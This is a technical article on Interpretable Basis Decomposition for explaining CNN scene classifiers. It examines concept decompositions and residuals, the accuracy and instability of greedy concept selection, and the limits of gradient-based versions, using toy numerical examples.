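h_k(a) = w_k·a + b_k = s_1(q_1·a) + … + s_n(q_n·a) + r·a + b_k

Zhou and colleagues rank the concepts by their contributions s_i(q_i·a) and show the top ones.

Suppose the toy selection stops at "sofa" and "armchair", and let b_k be zero. For two images, the split is:

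| Pooled vector a | Sofa | Armchair | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 18 | 15 | 4 | 37 |
| (1, 1, 6) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 25 |

Both rows use the same decomposition of the class vector, but the residual contributes 11% of the first score and 48% of the second. This is because the second image contains a lot of whatever the third channel detects, which neither selected concept describes. The order of the two concepts' contributions also changes, although "sofa" has the larger coefficient in both rows.

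A contribution can also be negative when the coefficient is positive, because the coefficient is fixed for the class but q_i·a depends on the image. For example, suppose "bed" has a coefficient of 5 in the class "bedroom". For an image with a = (1, 2, 0), the dot product with the "bed" direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) is −1, so "bed" contributes −5 to the score. The contribution is negative because this image's activations point away from the "bed" direction, not because beds count against bedrooms. This can easily happen in real networks, even though activations are often non-negative, because a concept direction usually has negative entries, and more of them once the mean has been subtracted.

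The original concept classifier had a constant, b_c, that set the boundary between "present" and "absent". IBD discards this constant when it turns the classifier into a direction, so zero does not mark that boundary. A concept can therefore make a positive contribution to an image in which its own classifier would not have detected it.

The split explains the score of one class, but a prediction also depends on the scores of the other classes. "Hedge" may raise the scores of "topiary garden" and "formal garden", another Places365 class, by similar amounts. Its contribution would then be large but would do little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than the other. To explain that, one could apply the same procedure to the difference between the two class vectors.

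The predictions don't determine the vector that IBD decomposes. Adding the same vector v to every class's weight vector changes every score by v·a, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the explanations. In the toy network, adding (0, 0, 10) to every class vector turns "living room" into (10, 3, 12) and changes its first concept from "sofa" to "lamp". Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to shrink any such shared part, so the effect may be small in practice. Subtracting the mean class vector before the decomposition would remove it.

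### One heatmap per concept

As with the CAM, the dot product can move inside the average, which turns each contribution into a map:

s_i(q_i·a) = (1/N) Σ s_i q_i·A(x, y)

Zhou and colleagues define the heatmap of a concept as q_i·A, without the coefficient s_i. Omitting s_i doesn't change the pattern, because it only scales the whole map. But since w_k = Σ s_iq_i + r, recovering the CAM requires multiplying each heatmap by its coefficient, summing the results, and adding the residual's map, r·A(x, y).

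Since some values are negative, a single concept map can exceed the CAM. In the four-cell image from the first section, "hedge" had a value of 4.4 in the bottom left cell, where the CAM was 4 and the residual was −0.4. With larger residuals, a concept map could be bright in a region that barely affects the class score, and a reader who sees only that map would not notice.

In most of their examples, Zhou and colleagues show the three concepts with the largest contributions and leave out the residual map. An experiment with a related method, which uses an unnamed direction and computes heatmaps differently, suggests that this could hide something important. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), researchers made invisible changes to 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers so that their heatmaps resembled those of unrelated images. They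 then split each manipulated heatmap into a part along the direction most relevant to the class and a remainder. The first part still looked like the original heatmap, while the remainder contained features of both the original and the unrelated one.

### The topiary garden

For the photograph of a topiary garden, the full list of contributions that Zhou and colleagues report is:

| Component | Contribution | Running total |
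|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% | 28.56% |
| Tail | 6.60% | 35.16% |
| Brush | 5.72% | 40.88% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% | 46.05% |
| Sheep | 4.53% | 50.58% |
| Flower | 3.44% | 54.02% |
| Residual | 45.97% | 99.99% |

They give no formula for the percentages, but they describe those in a later set of examples as contributions to the score. The natural reading is

share of concept i = s_i(q_i·a) / (w_k·a)

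with r·a in place of s_i(q_i·a) for the residual. The total of 99.99% fits this reading, since the missing hundredth is rounding. It also leaves no room for b_k, so the percentages probably refer to w_k·a without the constant. If w_k·a were 20, for instance, "hedge" would provide 4.2 points, the other six concepts together 6.6 and the residual 9.2.

A total of 100% is also consistent with another formula, which divides s_i(q_i·w_k) by w_k·w_k and gives shares of the class vector itself. Those shares, however, would be the same for every image of a class. The "living room" example doesn't show which formula was used, because it lists only "wall", "sofa", "table" (6.25%) and the residual, which add up to 80.55%.

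Under the score reading, the percentages behave like shares of a whole only if all the terms are positive. In the "bedroom" example above, if everything other than "bed" contributed 15 points, the score would be 10, with "bed" at −50% and the rest at 150%. This problem does not arise in the topiary example because all eight terms are positive.

Removing the actual hedges would also not necessarily lower the score by 21%, because a coefficient does not measure a concept's effect, as the example of sheep and grass showed. "Hedge" is by far the largest named component, but the unnamed part is more than twice as large.

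### The residual of 65.9%

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the mean residual of 65.9% on ResNet50 that most of the network's behaviour is "orthogonal to the explained concepts". They note that the method can identify only concepts in its dictionary, and that even with a vast dictionary the residual might not approach zero, because a network may rely on visual features that match no natural human concept.

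It isn't clear what the 65.9% is a percentage of. If it is the residual's share of the score, averaged over images, then the named concepts provide about a third of a typical score. But Zhou and colleagues describe the figure as measuring the "magnitude of the residual", which suggests the length of r relative to that of w_k. In that case the residual accounts for 43% of the squared length of the class vector (0.659² = 0.434), the named part has a cosine of 0.75 with the class vector, and "most of the behaviour" would be too pessimistic. These measures can differ widely. In the toy example with two concepts, the residual is 18.8% of the length of the class vector and 3.5% of its squared length, while its share of the score was 11% for one image and 48% for the other. The 65.9% is comparable with the 45.97% for the topiary garden only if both are shares of the score.

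If the 65.9% does refer to length, the chosen concepts do much better than random directions would. The final activation vector of ResNet50 has 2,048 entries, and almost any two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. A rough calculation suggests that the best seven of 660 random directions would leave about 99% of a class vector's length unexplained. However, directions learned from the network's own activations would probably beat random ones even if their names were wrong, so this doesn't show that the names are right.

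The second limit also needs a qualification, because the dictionary can make the residual vanish for purely geometric reasons. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) applied IBD's training procedure to ResNet18 and a version of VGG16 and obtained 660 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Unless these directions all lie in a smaller subspace, any vector in the space, even a random one, can be written exactly as a weighted sum of them.

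Requiring positive coefficients may not prevent this. If the mean that IBD subtracts from the classifier weights is taken over all 660 concepts, the shifted vectors sum to zero. The negative of any one of them is then the sum of the other 659, so positive coefficients can produce negative evidence if enough concepts are used. For ResNet18, the residual would usually reach zero with the whole dictionary, whether or not the network relies on human concepts. This does not apply to ResNet50, because 660 directions cannot span its 2,048 dimensions. A small residual is therefore informative only if a few concepts are enough to reach it.

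A large residual can also have several causes. The dictionary may lack the right concept or contain a poor estimate of its direction. The class may depend on evidence against it, which IBD cannot express in a short list. The list may have been cut off too early, or the greedy procedure may have picked a worse set than another of the same size. Fitting all 660 concepts at once with non-negative coefficients would help to separate these causes, because any remaining residual could not come from the cut-off or the greedy order. Zhou and colleagues report only the mean, so it is unclear how much of the 65.9% comes from missing concepts and how much from the way concepts are selected.

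## Why greedy selection can be inaccurate and unstable

In their review of earlier work, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object to IBD's selection step in one sentence: "Using greedy methods can also potentially result in inaccurate and unstable results." They give no example, proof or reference. Their experiments with IBD's concept classifiers examine the concept directions, not how IBD chooses among them, so their claim about IBD is a conjecture. But greedy selection is much older than IBD, and statisticians and signal-processing researchers know a good deal about when it fails.

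A selection of concepts is inaccurate if another set of the same size would reconstruct the class vector better. It is unstable if a small change in the network, the concept data or the dictionary greatly changes which concepts are chosen. Either fault can occur without the other, and fixing one may not help with the other.

### What has to change before the list changes

IBD returns the same concepts for a class every time unless the class vector, dictionary or stopping rule changes, or two candidates tie exactly and the code breaks the tie arbitrarily. Changing the image doesn't alter the list, because the basic form of IBD makes one list per class.

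Retraining the concept classifiers moves the concept directions, slightly if only the random negatives differ and a great deal if the images come from another dataset. Adding a concept to the dictionary matters if IBD selects it at one of the steps. Removing a concept that IBD did not select affects the comparisons only through the small shift from recomputing the mean weight vector. Retraining the network changes the class vectors and the whole activation space, so the concept classifiers need retraining too.

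If the two best candidates at some step score almost equally, a tiny change can reverse their order. Every later step works with the residual that the earlier choices leave, so one early reversal can change the rest of the list.

### A dictionary of three concepts

A small example shows both faults. The class "television room" has the weight vector w = (1, 1, 0), and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1:

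- "sofa", q₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- "television", q₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- "coffee table", q₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)

The third direction overlaps with the other two, as it might if coffee tables usually stand between a sofa and a television and the classifier has picked up some of both. The class vector is exactly 1 × sofa + 1 × television. With a limit of two concepts, greedy selection doesn't find this:

| Step | Candidate | Coefficients after refitting | Squared residual |
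|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sofa | sofa 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Television | television 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Coffee table | coffee table 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Sofa | coffee table 0.94, sofa 0.44 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | Television | coffee table 0.94, television 0.44 | 0.4375 |

Greedy selection picks "coffee table" first because it is the best single concept. The mistake is keeping it when a second concept can be added. The greedy pair leaves 22% of w's squared length of 2 unexplained, while "sofa" and "television" together leave nothing unexplained. All the refitted coefficients are positive, so the sign constraint has no effect and OMP would make the same choices.

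The second step is a tie, so a slight change in the class vector can decide which concept is selected. Suppose that two training runs of the network yield the vectors (1.01, 1, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0), with the same concept directions. The vectors differ by 1.4% of their length. The exact coefficient of "sofa" falls from 1.01 to 0.99, and that of "television" stays at 1. But greedy selection returns "coffee table" and "sofa" for the first network and "coffee table" and "television" for the second.

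The difference carries over to the explanations of single images. Take an image with a sofa but no television, whose pooled activation vector is (4, 0, 0). The two networks give it scores of 4.04 and 3.96:

| Class vector | Coffee table | Sofa | Television | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1, 0) | 2.25 | 1.79 | not chosen | 0 | 4.04 |
| (0.99, 1, 0) | 2.23 | not chosen | 0 | 1.73 | 3.96 |

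In one explanation, "sofa" accounts for 44% of the score. In the other, "sofa" is absent and a similar share is not attributed to any named concept. The exact decomposition attributes the whole score to "sofa" in both cases.

Retraining a concept classifier can have a similar effect. If the "coffee table" direction moves to (0.49, 0.49, 0.721), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the old one, its dot product with (1, 1, 0) drops from 1.2 to 0.98. "Sofa" and "television" each have a dot product of 1, so greedy selection now finds the exact pair. It also finds the exact pair without "coffee table" in the dictionary, so adding that concept to a dictionary of "sofa" and "television" makes the two-concept explanation worse. A search through all pairs would not have this problem, because it could still choose the old pair.

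The same directions also show that each fault can occur without the other. For the class vector (1.2, 1, 0), greedy selection picks "coffee table" and then "sofa", both by a clear margin, so a small change in the vector doesn't alter the list. This selection is stable but inaccurate, because "sofa" and "television" would represent the vector exactly. If "coffee table" is removed and only one concept is allowed, greedy selection finds the best concept but is unstable. It picks "sofa" for (1.01, 1, 0) and "television" for (0.99, 1, 0).

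### When greedy selection must find the right concepts

A condition due to Tropp separates dictionaries in which greedy selection is safe from those in which it can go wrong. Let S be a set of k independent directions that together produce the class vector exactly. Approximate some other direction q_j as well as possible by the members of S, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients c_i. The condition requires this sum to be less than 1 for every direction outside S:

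max over j outside S of Σ |c_i| < 1

The reason is short. As long as greedy selection has chosen only members of S, the residual r is itself a combination of members of S. It is therefore perpendicular to the part of q_j that S can't reproduce, which gives

|r·q_j| = |Σ c_i (r·q_i)| ≤ (Σ |c_i|) × max |r·q_i|

If the sum is below 1, the direction outside S has a smaller dot product with the residual than the best member of S. OMP then picks a member of S at every step and finishes after at most k steps.

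In the example, the part of "coffee table" that the other two concepts can reproduce is 0.6 × sofa + 0.6 × television. The weights sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. Greedy selection therefore picks a wrong concept for some class vectors made from "sofa" and "television", but not necessarily for all of them. For the vector (1, t, 0), with t between 0 and 1, it picks "coffee table" first only if 0.6(1 + t) > 1, which means t > 2/3. With (1, 0.5, 0), it picks "sofa" and then "television". The example uses the worst case, in which both concepts have equal weight.

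Tropp proved his result for OMP, but IBD's rule is a form of OLS. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* proves that the same condition suffices for OLS. If the condition fails, some vector makes OLS choose wrongly at the first step, as with OMP, because the two methods' first steps are identical.

OLS also has two advantages over OMP. Once OLS has found all but one of the right concepts, it normally finds the last one, since only that concept brings the residual to zero, while OMP can still fail at this point. And for some dictionaries, OMP never selects certain sets of concepts, whatever vector it decomposes. This doesn't happen with OLS as long as no small group of directions is linearly dependent.

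Greedy selection can also correct a wrong choice in later steps. In the example, a third step adds the missing concept, which brings both the residual and the coefficient of "coffee table" to zero. *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* describes this kind of late recovery for OMP, which takes more than k steps and requires discarding the concepts with zero coefficients afterwards. The example therefore needs a limit of three concepts to recover the correct two. This suggests that IBD could guard against wrong choices with little extra computation by selecting more concepts than the explanation can hold and then removing those that contribute least to the fit.

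### Coherence and the sign constraint

Tropp's condition is awkward to check because it refers to the right set S, which nobody knows in advance. As *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS* (2012) recounts, Tropp therefore also proposed a stricter condition that is easier to evaluate and covers every set of k concepts. It uses only the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two directions of the dictionary:

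μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For two concepts the limit is 1/3, and the example has a coherence of 0.6. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) relaxes the limit for vectors whose coefficients differ in size. The more steeply the coefficients decay, the closer the limit comes to 1/k, where k is the number of concepts, and no guarantee based on coherence alone can go beyond that. This agrees with the calculation above, in which unequal coefficients helped. But the example's coherence is still too high, because 1/k is 1/2 for two concepts.

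The sign constraint makes IBD's rule a non-negative version of OLS. Yaghoobi, Wu and Davies (2015) published a fast implementation of this version. *Non-Negative Orthogonal Greedy Algorithms* (Nguyen, Idier and colleagues, 2019) later covered it together with non-negative OMP, since both solve a non-negative least-squares problem at every step.

Bruckstein and colleagues stated the coherence bound for non-negative OMP without proof, and Kim and colleagues proved a much stricter condition, which only sets of one or two concepts can satisfy. The bound is hard to prove because low coherence limits the absolute values of dot products, while a rule with a sign constraint compares their signed values. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *K-step analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms for non-negative sparse representations*. They proved that if the true coefficients are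 positive and μ < 1/(2k − 1), then all coefficients in ordinary OMP and OLS stay positive at every step, so the non-negative versions make the same choices as the ordinary ones.

So the coherence bound holds for IBD's rule. It is less clear whether Tropp's weaker condition also applies, because *Exact recovery analysis of non-negative orthogonal greedy algorithms* treats guarantees weaker than the coherence bound as an open issue. The example shows that the sign constraint does not prevent greedy selection from choosing wrongly, since the correct answer and the greedy answer both have positive coefficients.

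### How far IBD is from these guarantees

An explanation with seven concepts, as in the topiary garden, would need a coherence below 1/13, or about 0.077. Even 660 random directions would exceed this. They form 217,470 pairs, and a rough calculation puts the largest cosine at about 0.2 in ResNet18's 512 dimensions and 0.1 in ResNet50's 2,048. Learned directions for related things, such as sofas and armchairs, are probably much more similar than that. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which studies how networks represent hierarchies of concepts, also allows directions on the same level of a hierarchy to overlap. IBD therefore can't rely on the coherence bound.

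IBD may still often pick the right concepts, because the bound depends only on the most similar pair in the whole dictionary, while Tropp's condition depends on how well a particular set can approximate the directions outside it. For seven random directions in 512 dimensions, the sum in Tropp's condition would typically be about 0.25, well below 1. Learned directions may not give a sum this low, but anyone who has them can check by computing it for the concepts that IBD chose for a class.

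*Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* reports the average sum for sets of ten directions from artificial dictionaries of 1,000 directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each direction combined random numbers with a component common to all. As the common component became stronger, the average rose from 7 to 54 and then to 322. IBD subtracts the mean weight vector from all its classifiers, which removes this kind of component, so the sum should be smaller for its dictionary than for the raw classifier weights. But the subtraction doesn't remove similarities within smaller groups, such as kinds of seating or farm animals.

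A more basic problem is that all these theorems assume a short list of concepts produces the class vector exactly or nearly so. *Sign preservation analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms* extends the result for positive coefficients to noisy vectors, but such extensions tolerate only a limited amount of noise. With a mean residual of 65.9% on ResNet50, much of IBD's class vector would have to count as noise. If no short list is right, we can still ask how much better the best list of the same length would be than the greedy one, but it makes little sense to ask whether greedy selection finds the right list.

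### Short lists and stability

Even a perfect search would not make the lists stable. As the class vector moves gradually from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the best single concept must switch from "sofa" to "television" at some point, and near that point an arbitrarily small change in the vector can change which one is best. Lists of seven concepts have such switching points too, and greedy selection adds more. In the example, "sofa" and "television" are the best pair for every class vector that combines the two with positive coefficients, but the greedy pair is not the same for all of these vectors.

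In the 1990s, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that choosing a subset of variables for a regression is unstable, because a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression, which keeps all variables and shrinks their coefficients, changes only gradually. Breiman proposed perturbing the data many times, repeating the selection each time and averaging the results. For IBD, this would mean retraining the concept classifiers repeatedly and reporting how often each concept appears. In the example, small random changes to the class vector would put "coffee table" on every list, and "sofa" and "television" each on about half. The average would be stable, but it would contain three concepts instead of two and still include the wrong one.

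Xu, Caramanis and Mannor later proved that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and stable. They call an algorithm sparse if, given two identical features, it assigns a weight of zero to at least one of them. They call it stable if removing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the training set grows. The result covers methods without a greedy step, including the lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute coefficients. It applies to IBD only by analogy, because IBD approximates a single vector and the theorem concerns prediction errors, not which concepts are listed. For example, if a dictionary contained "sofa" and "couch" with almost the same direction, a method that lists only one of them would have to choose based on tiny differences, so the list would be unstable but would hardly mislead the reader.

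By contrast, a switch from "sofa" to "television" changes the meaning of the explanation. Counting how many names change is therefore not enough to judge whether the instability is harmful.

### Why people use greedy selection anyway

The obvious alternative is to search for the best set directly, but this is computationally hard. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) reviews the known results. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the smallest set of directions that approximates a vector to within a given error is NP-hard. A fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found any. Davis and colleagues proved that finding the best approximation with a fixed number of directions, which is IBD's problem without the sign constraint, is also NP-hard.

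The proofs start from a puzzle in which one is given a collection of triplets of objects and must decide whether some of them together contain every object exactly once. Each triplet becomes a vector with a 1 for each of its three objects and 0 elsewhere, and the target vector consists entirely of ones. With m objects, m/3 of these vectors can produce the target exactly only if their triplets solve the puzzle, so a fast method for finding the smallest decomposition would also solve the puzzle quickly. Every coefficient in a solution is 0 or 1, so the argument still holds when negative coefficients are banned. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the problem remains NP-hard with this constraint, which IBD imposes.

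NP-hardness alone doesn't justify leaving the accuracy of greedy selection unmeasured, because it concerns the worst case as problems grow, and IBD's problem has a fixed size of 660 concepts. Exhaustive search is feasible for short lists, since there are 217,470 pairs and about 48 million triples, and each requires only a tiny fit. One could therefore find the best triple for each class in a sample and compare it with IBD's first three concepts. For longer lists, Nadisic (2022) developed a branch-and-bound algorithm in his doctoral thesis to solve non-negative least squares exactly with a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. Methods of this kind rule out whole groups of sets without testing each one. Whether they can handle seven concepts out of 660 depends on the dictionary.

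A better defence is that greedy selection often comes close to the best set. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied forward regression, which is IBD's rule without the sign constraint. They measure a set of concepts by R², which for vectors is the share of the squared length that the set explains. They prove that

R²(greedy set) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × R²(best set of the same size)

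Here γ, the submodularity ratio, compares what concepts explain separately with what they explain together. Suppose L contains some or all of the concepts that greedy selection has already chosen, and up to k further concepts are considered. The ratio is the sum of the gains in R² from adding each further concept to L separately, divided by the gain from adding them all at once. γ is the smallest such ratio. A low value means that some concepts explain little separately but a lot together, so a procedure that tests one concept at a time will undervalue them.

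This happens in the example. Once "coffee table" is on the list, adding "sofa" or "television" alone reduces the squared residual by 0.1225, while adding both reduces it by 0.56. The two separate reductions sum to 0.245, so the ratio is 0.245/0.56 = 0.44, the smallest that occurs. Greedy selection must therefore reach at least 35% of the best R², and it actually reaches 78%.

Each group of 2k directions has a matrix of dot products, and Das and Kempe also show that γ is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of any of these matrices. This eigenvalue is close to zero if some of the directions are almost linearly dependent. In the example it is 0.15, which guarantees only 14% of the best R². Unlike the theorems on exact recovery, these guarantees apply to any vector, including one that no short list of directions can reproduce, and they remain meaningful at higher coherence. Das and Kempe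 report that greedy methods often did very well in experiments even when the variables were strongly correlated, and that γ was considerably larger than the eigenvalues suggested.

The result is only moderately reassuring for IBD. The theorem doesn't cover the sign constraint, and the value of γ for IBD's dictionary is unknown. Even at γ = 1, the theorem guarantees only 63% of the best R². If the residual of 65.9% refers to the length of the class vector, the named concepts explain 57% of its squared length, and the guarantee would still allow another set of the same size to explain 90%. The guarantee also concerns only the quality of the fit. Two sets can fit almost equally well and have no concept in common, so the selection could be unstable even if the guarantee were strong.

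### The missing experiment

One could test how much this matters in practice by keeping the network and its class vectors fixed and retraining all 660 concept classifiers perhaps twenty times, each time with new random negatives and a new random sample of the concept images. One could then run IBD's selection on each resulting dictionary, with the same stopping rule, and compare the lists of selected concepts for every class.

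The natural measure of overlap is the number of concepts that two lists share, divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of seven with five concepts in common score 5/9, or 0.56. By chance, two such lists would share 0.07 concepts on average. Switching from "sofa" to "armchair" matters less than switching from "sofa" to "television", so the comparison should also include the cosine between the two approximations Σ s_iq_i. If the names vary but the approximations hardly do, the procedure is choosing between near-synonyms. The explanations differ in substance when the approximations vary too.

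Overlap alone would not show whether greedy selection is to blame, since the directions themselves change between runs. The experiment therefore needs a method without a greedy step that works with the same dictionaries. One candidate is non-negative least squares over all 660 concepts at once:

minimise ‖w_k − (s_1q_1 + … + s_660q_660)‖ with every s_i ≥ 0

This problem is convex, so concepts aren't selected in any order, and any locally best solution is also the best overall. The approximation is unique, and when the class vector changes, the approximation moves no further than the vector does. If the directions are linearly independent, the coefficients are also unique and change continuously, so a concept can leave the list only after its coefficient has shrunk to zero. In the example, greedy selection drops "sofa" from 0.45 to zero. Solving this problem instead would change the coefficients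 of "sofa" and "television" from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) and keep "coffee table" at zero.

The 660 directions can be linearly independent in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions but not in ResNet18's 512, where many different sets of coefficients can give the same approximation. Even in ResNet50, the directions are dependent if the weight vectors sum to zero after IBD subtracts the mean. Every coefficient can then be increased, by amounts in fixed proportion to one another, without changing the approximation. Any negative coefficients can therefore be made positive, so the sign constraint doesn't rule out any approximation. Even the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients would generally give positive coefficients to 659 of the 660 concepts, too many for a useful explanation.

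One way around this is to leave out the subtraction for both methods and drop small coefficients after the fit. *Sparse recovery by thresholded non-negative least squares* reports that this works very well for a broad class of problems, and Foucart and Koslicki, in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*, also recover sparse vectors with a standard non-negative solver. Both results concern vectors that really are sparse, so they would not automatically apply here. The other way is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients and raise it until about seven concepts remain. The problem stays convex, but this is a form of the lasso, so Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's result gives reason not to expect perfect stability.

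If the lists from the convex method vary as much as IBD's, the cause is the directions or the demand for a short list, and replacing the greedy step would achieve little. If they vary much less at the same length and with a similar residual, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili were right about instability. Comparing IBD's first three concepts with the best triple would test their claim about inaccuracy. A preliminary check that needs no retraining is to record, for each class, how far the chosen concept was ahead of the runner-up at each step. The list is fragile where that margin is small.

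The results would also help to judge Zhou and colleagues' comparisons between networks for classes such as "shoe shop". A difference between two networks' lists would show that the networks use different rules only if it were larger than the difference caused by changing only the concept classifiers for one network.

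## Dense layers, gradients and the need for a feature map

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's other objection is that IBD can explain only convolutional layers, so using it on a network with dense layers requires modifying the network first. In a dense layer, a separate weight connects each input to each output. AlexNet and VGG16 have three such layers between the last feature map and the class scores, and the first two also set negative results to zero. A class score in these networks is therefore not the dot product of a fixed vector with the average activations, so IBD has no class weight vector to decompose at the feature map.

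Both networks are more than ten years old, but the question is still relevant because many vision transformers don't average a feature map either.

### What Zhou and colleagues did with AlexNet and VGG16

Zhou and colleagues applied IBD to four networks. ResNet18 and ResNet50 already end in average pooling and one linear layer, so they needed no changes. To find out which concepts make up a class in AlexNet and VGG16, Zhou and colleagues replaced the dense layers with average pooling and a linear layer and retrained the networks. To explain single images with these two networks, they used Grad-CAM, which doesn't require replacing the dense layers.

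So the objection is right about the class-level experiment. The replacement reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did in the CAM experiments. A bigger problem is that retraining produces a different network. Zhou and colleagues' 2015 recipe for CAM even adds a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels. When IBD lists "boot" and "price tag" for the class "shoe shop", it describes a modified, retrained VGG16. That may be enough for comparing architectures, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a particular network already in use.

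For single images, the objection is wrong as stated. In the same paragraph, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe IBD as a "linear decomposition of the gradient", the version that leaves the network unchanged. It is more useful to ask what is lost by using this version.

### Putting a gradient in place of the class vector

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted heatmaps like those of CAM for networks of any design. They start from the gradient of the class score at the last feature map. For the cell at (x, y), the gradient ∇h_k(x, y) is a vector that states how fast the score would rise if each number in that cell's activation vector increased slightly. Averaging over the N cells gives a single vector:

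g = (1/N) Σ ∇h_k(x, y)

The heatmap is g·A(x, y), with negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues call g a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature map. If those layers are only average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient in every cell is w_k/N, so g points in the same direction as the class weight vector and the heatmap is the CAM without its negative parts.

Grad-CAM locates objects about as well as CAM. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG16 had a localisation error of 56.5% with one guess and 46.4% with five, compared with 57.2% and 45.1% for CAM on the retrained version. Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Both values are low, so a bright region in either heatmap is only a rough guide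 to how much the score changes when that region is covered.

The gradient version of IBD treats g as if it were w_k:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature map.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score in every cell and average it to get g.
3. Apply greedy selection to g, which gives g = s_1q_1 + … + s_nq_n + r.
4. Draw the heatmap q_i·A(x, y) for each chosen concept.

The network still has a feature map, so the concept directions come from the same mask-trained classifiers as before. The concept heatmaps, weighted by their coefficients, and the map of the residual add up to g·A(x, y), which is the heatmap before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The decomposition must leave out that last step, because setting negative values to zero in a sum gives a different result from doing so in each part. Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps without this step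 sometimes cover more than the class and locate it less well.

### Why the parts no longer add up to the score

A toy network shows what changes. The class is "television room", and the feature map has only two cells, left and right. Each activation vector has two numbers, S for "sofa" and T for "television", and the dictionary consists of these two channel directions. Two hidden units and an output layer compute the score:

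u₁ = max(0, 2S_left + T_right − 1)

u₂ = max(0, T_left + T_right − 3)

score = u₁ + 2u₂

In one photograph, the left cell is (3, 1) and the right cell is (1, 1.9). A second photograph is the same except that T_right is 2.1, which is just enough to switch on u₂.

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Gradient in the left cell | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient in the right cell | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
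| Average gradient g | (1, 0.5) | (1, 2.5) |
| Each cell's own gradient times its activations, summed | 7.9 | 14.3 |
| g times the activations, summed | 5.45 | 11.75 |
| "Sofa" part of that sum | 4 | 4 |
| "Television" part of that sum | 1.45 | 7.75 |

Neither sum equals the score. One reason is the thresholds. Between the last feature map and the class scores, AlexNet and VGG16 use only weighted sums, maxima and the step that sets negative values to zero. For such a network, the score can always be written as

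h_k = Σ ∇h_k(x, y)·A(x, y) + c

where c collects the constants of the units that are currently switched on. In the first photograph c is −1. In the second it is −7, because u₂ is now on and brings in its threshold of 3 with a weight of 2. The gradient correctly predicts what a small change to the activations would do, but it doesn't account for c.

The other reason is that the gradient is averaged over positions. A dense layer has separate weights for each position, and in the toy network a sofa on the left raises the score while a sofa on the right has no effect. The average gradient gives both the same credit. This error would remain even if the network had no thresholds.

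It also makes the percentages in an explanation ambiguous. In the second photograph, "television" contributes 106% of the score but 66% of the sum. Zhou and colleagues report percentage contributions to the score for AlexNet and VGG16 but don't explain how they calculated them for these networks.

Integrated gradients, a method published in 2017, removes both errors. It moves from a baseline, such as a feature map of zeros, to the actual activations in small steps, averages each cell's gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the cell's total change in activation. Cui and Fan (2026) repeat a simple example of why this helps in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. The function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient times the input is also zero, even though the input has raised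 the output by 1. The average gradient between x = 0 and x = 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct answer of 1.

In the toy network, integrated gradients attributes 5.24 points to "sofa" and 1.66 to "television" in the first photograph, and 5.26 and 2.04 in the second. These add up to the scores of 6.9 and 7.3. The attributions also hardly change between the photographs, whereas the average gradient raised the "television" part from 1.45 to 7.75. A version of IBD could use integrated gradients, but the sum would stay exact only if every cell kept its own vector, and each vector would need to be decomposed.

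The size of the error in practice depends on the layers between the feature map and the score. Cui and Fan multiplied each activation in VGG by its gradient, added up the products, and compared the sum with the output it was supposed to explain. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the mean error was 0.87 points at the last convolutional stage and 9.28 at the first. With integrated gradients, it was 0.13 at the last stage and 0.18 at the first. They kept each position's own gradient, so their figures don't include the error from averaging.

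Dropping all negative gradients raised the error at the last stage from 0.87 to 17.1. A class score therefore seems to contain a lot of negative evidence, which supports the suspicion that IBD's residuals are large partly because it doesn't allow negative coefficients.

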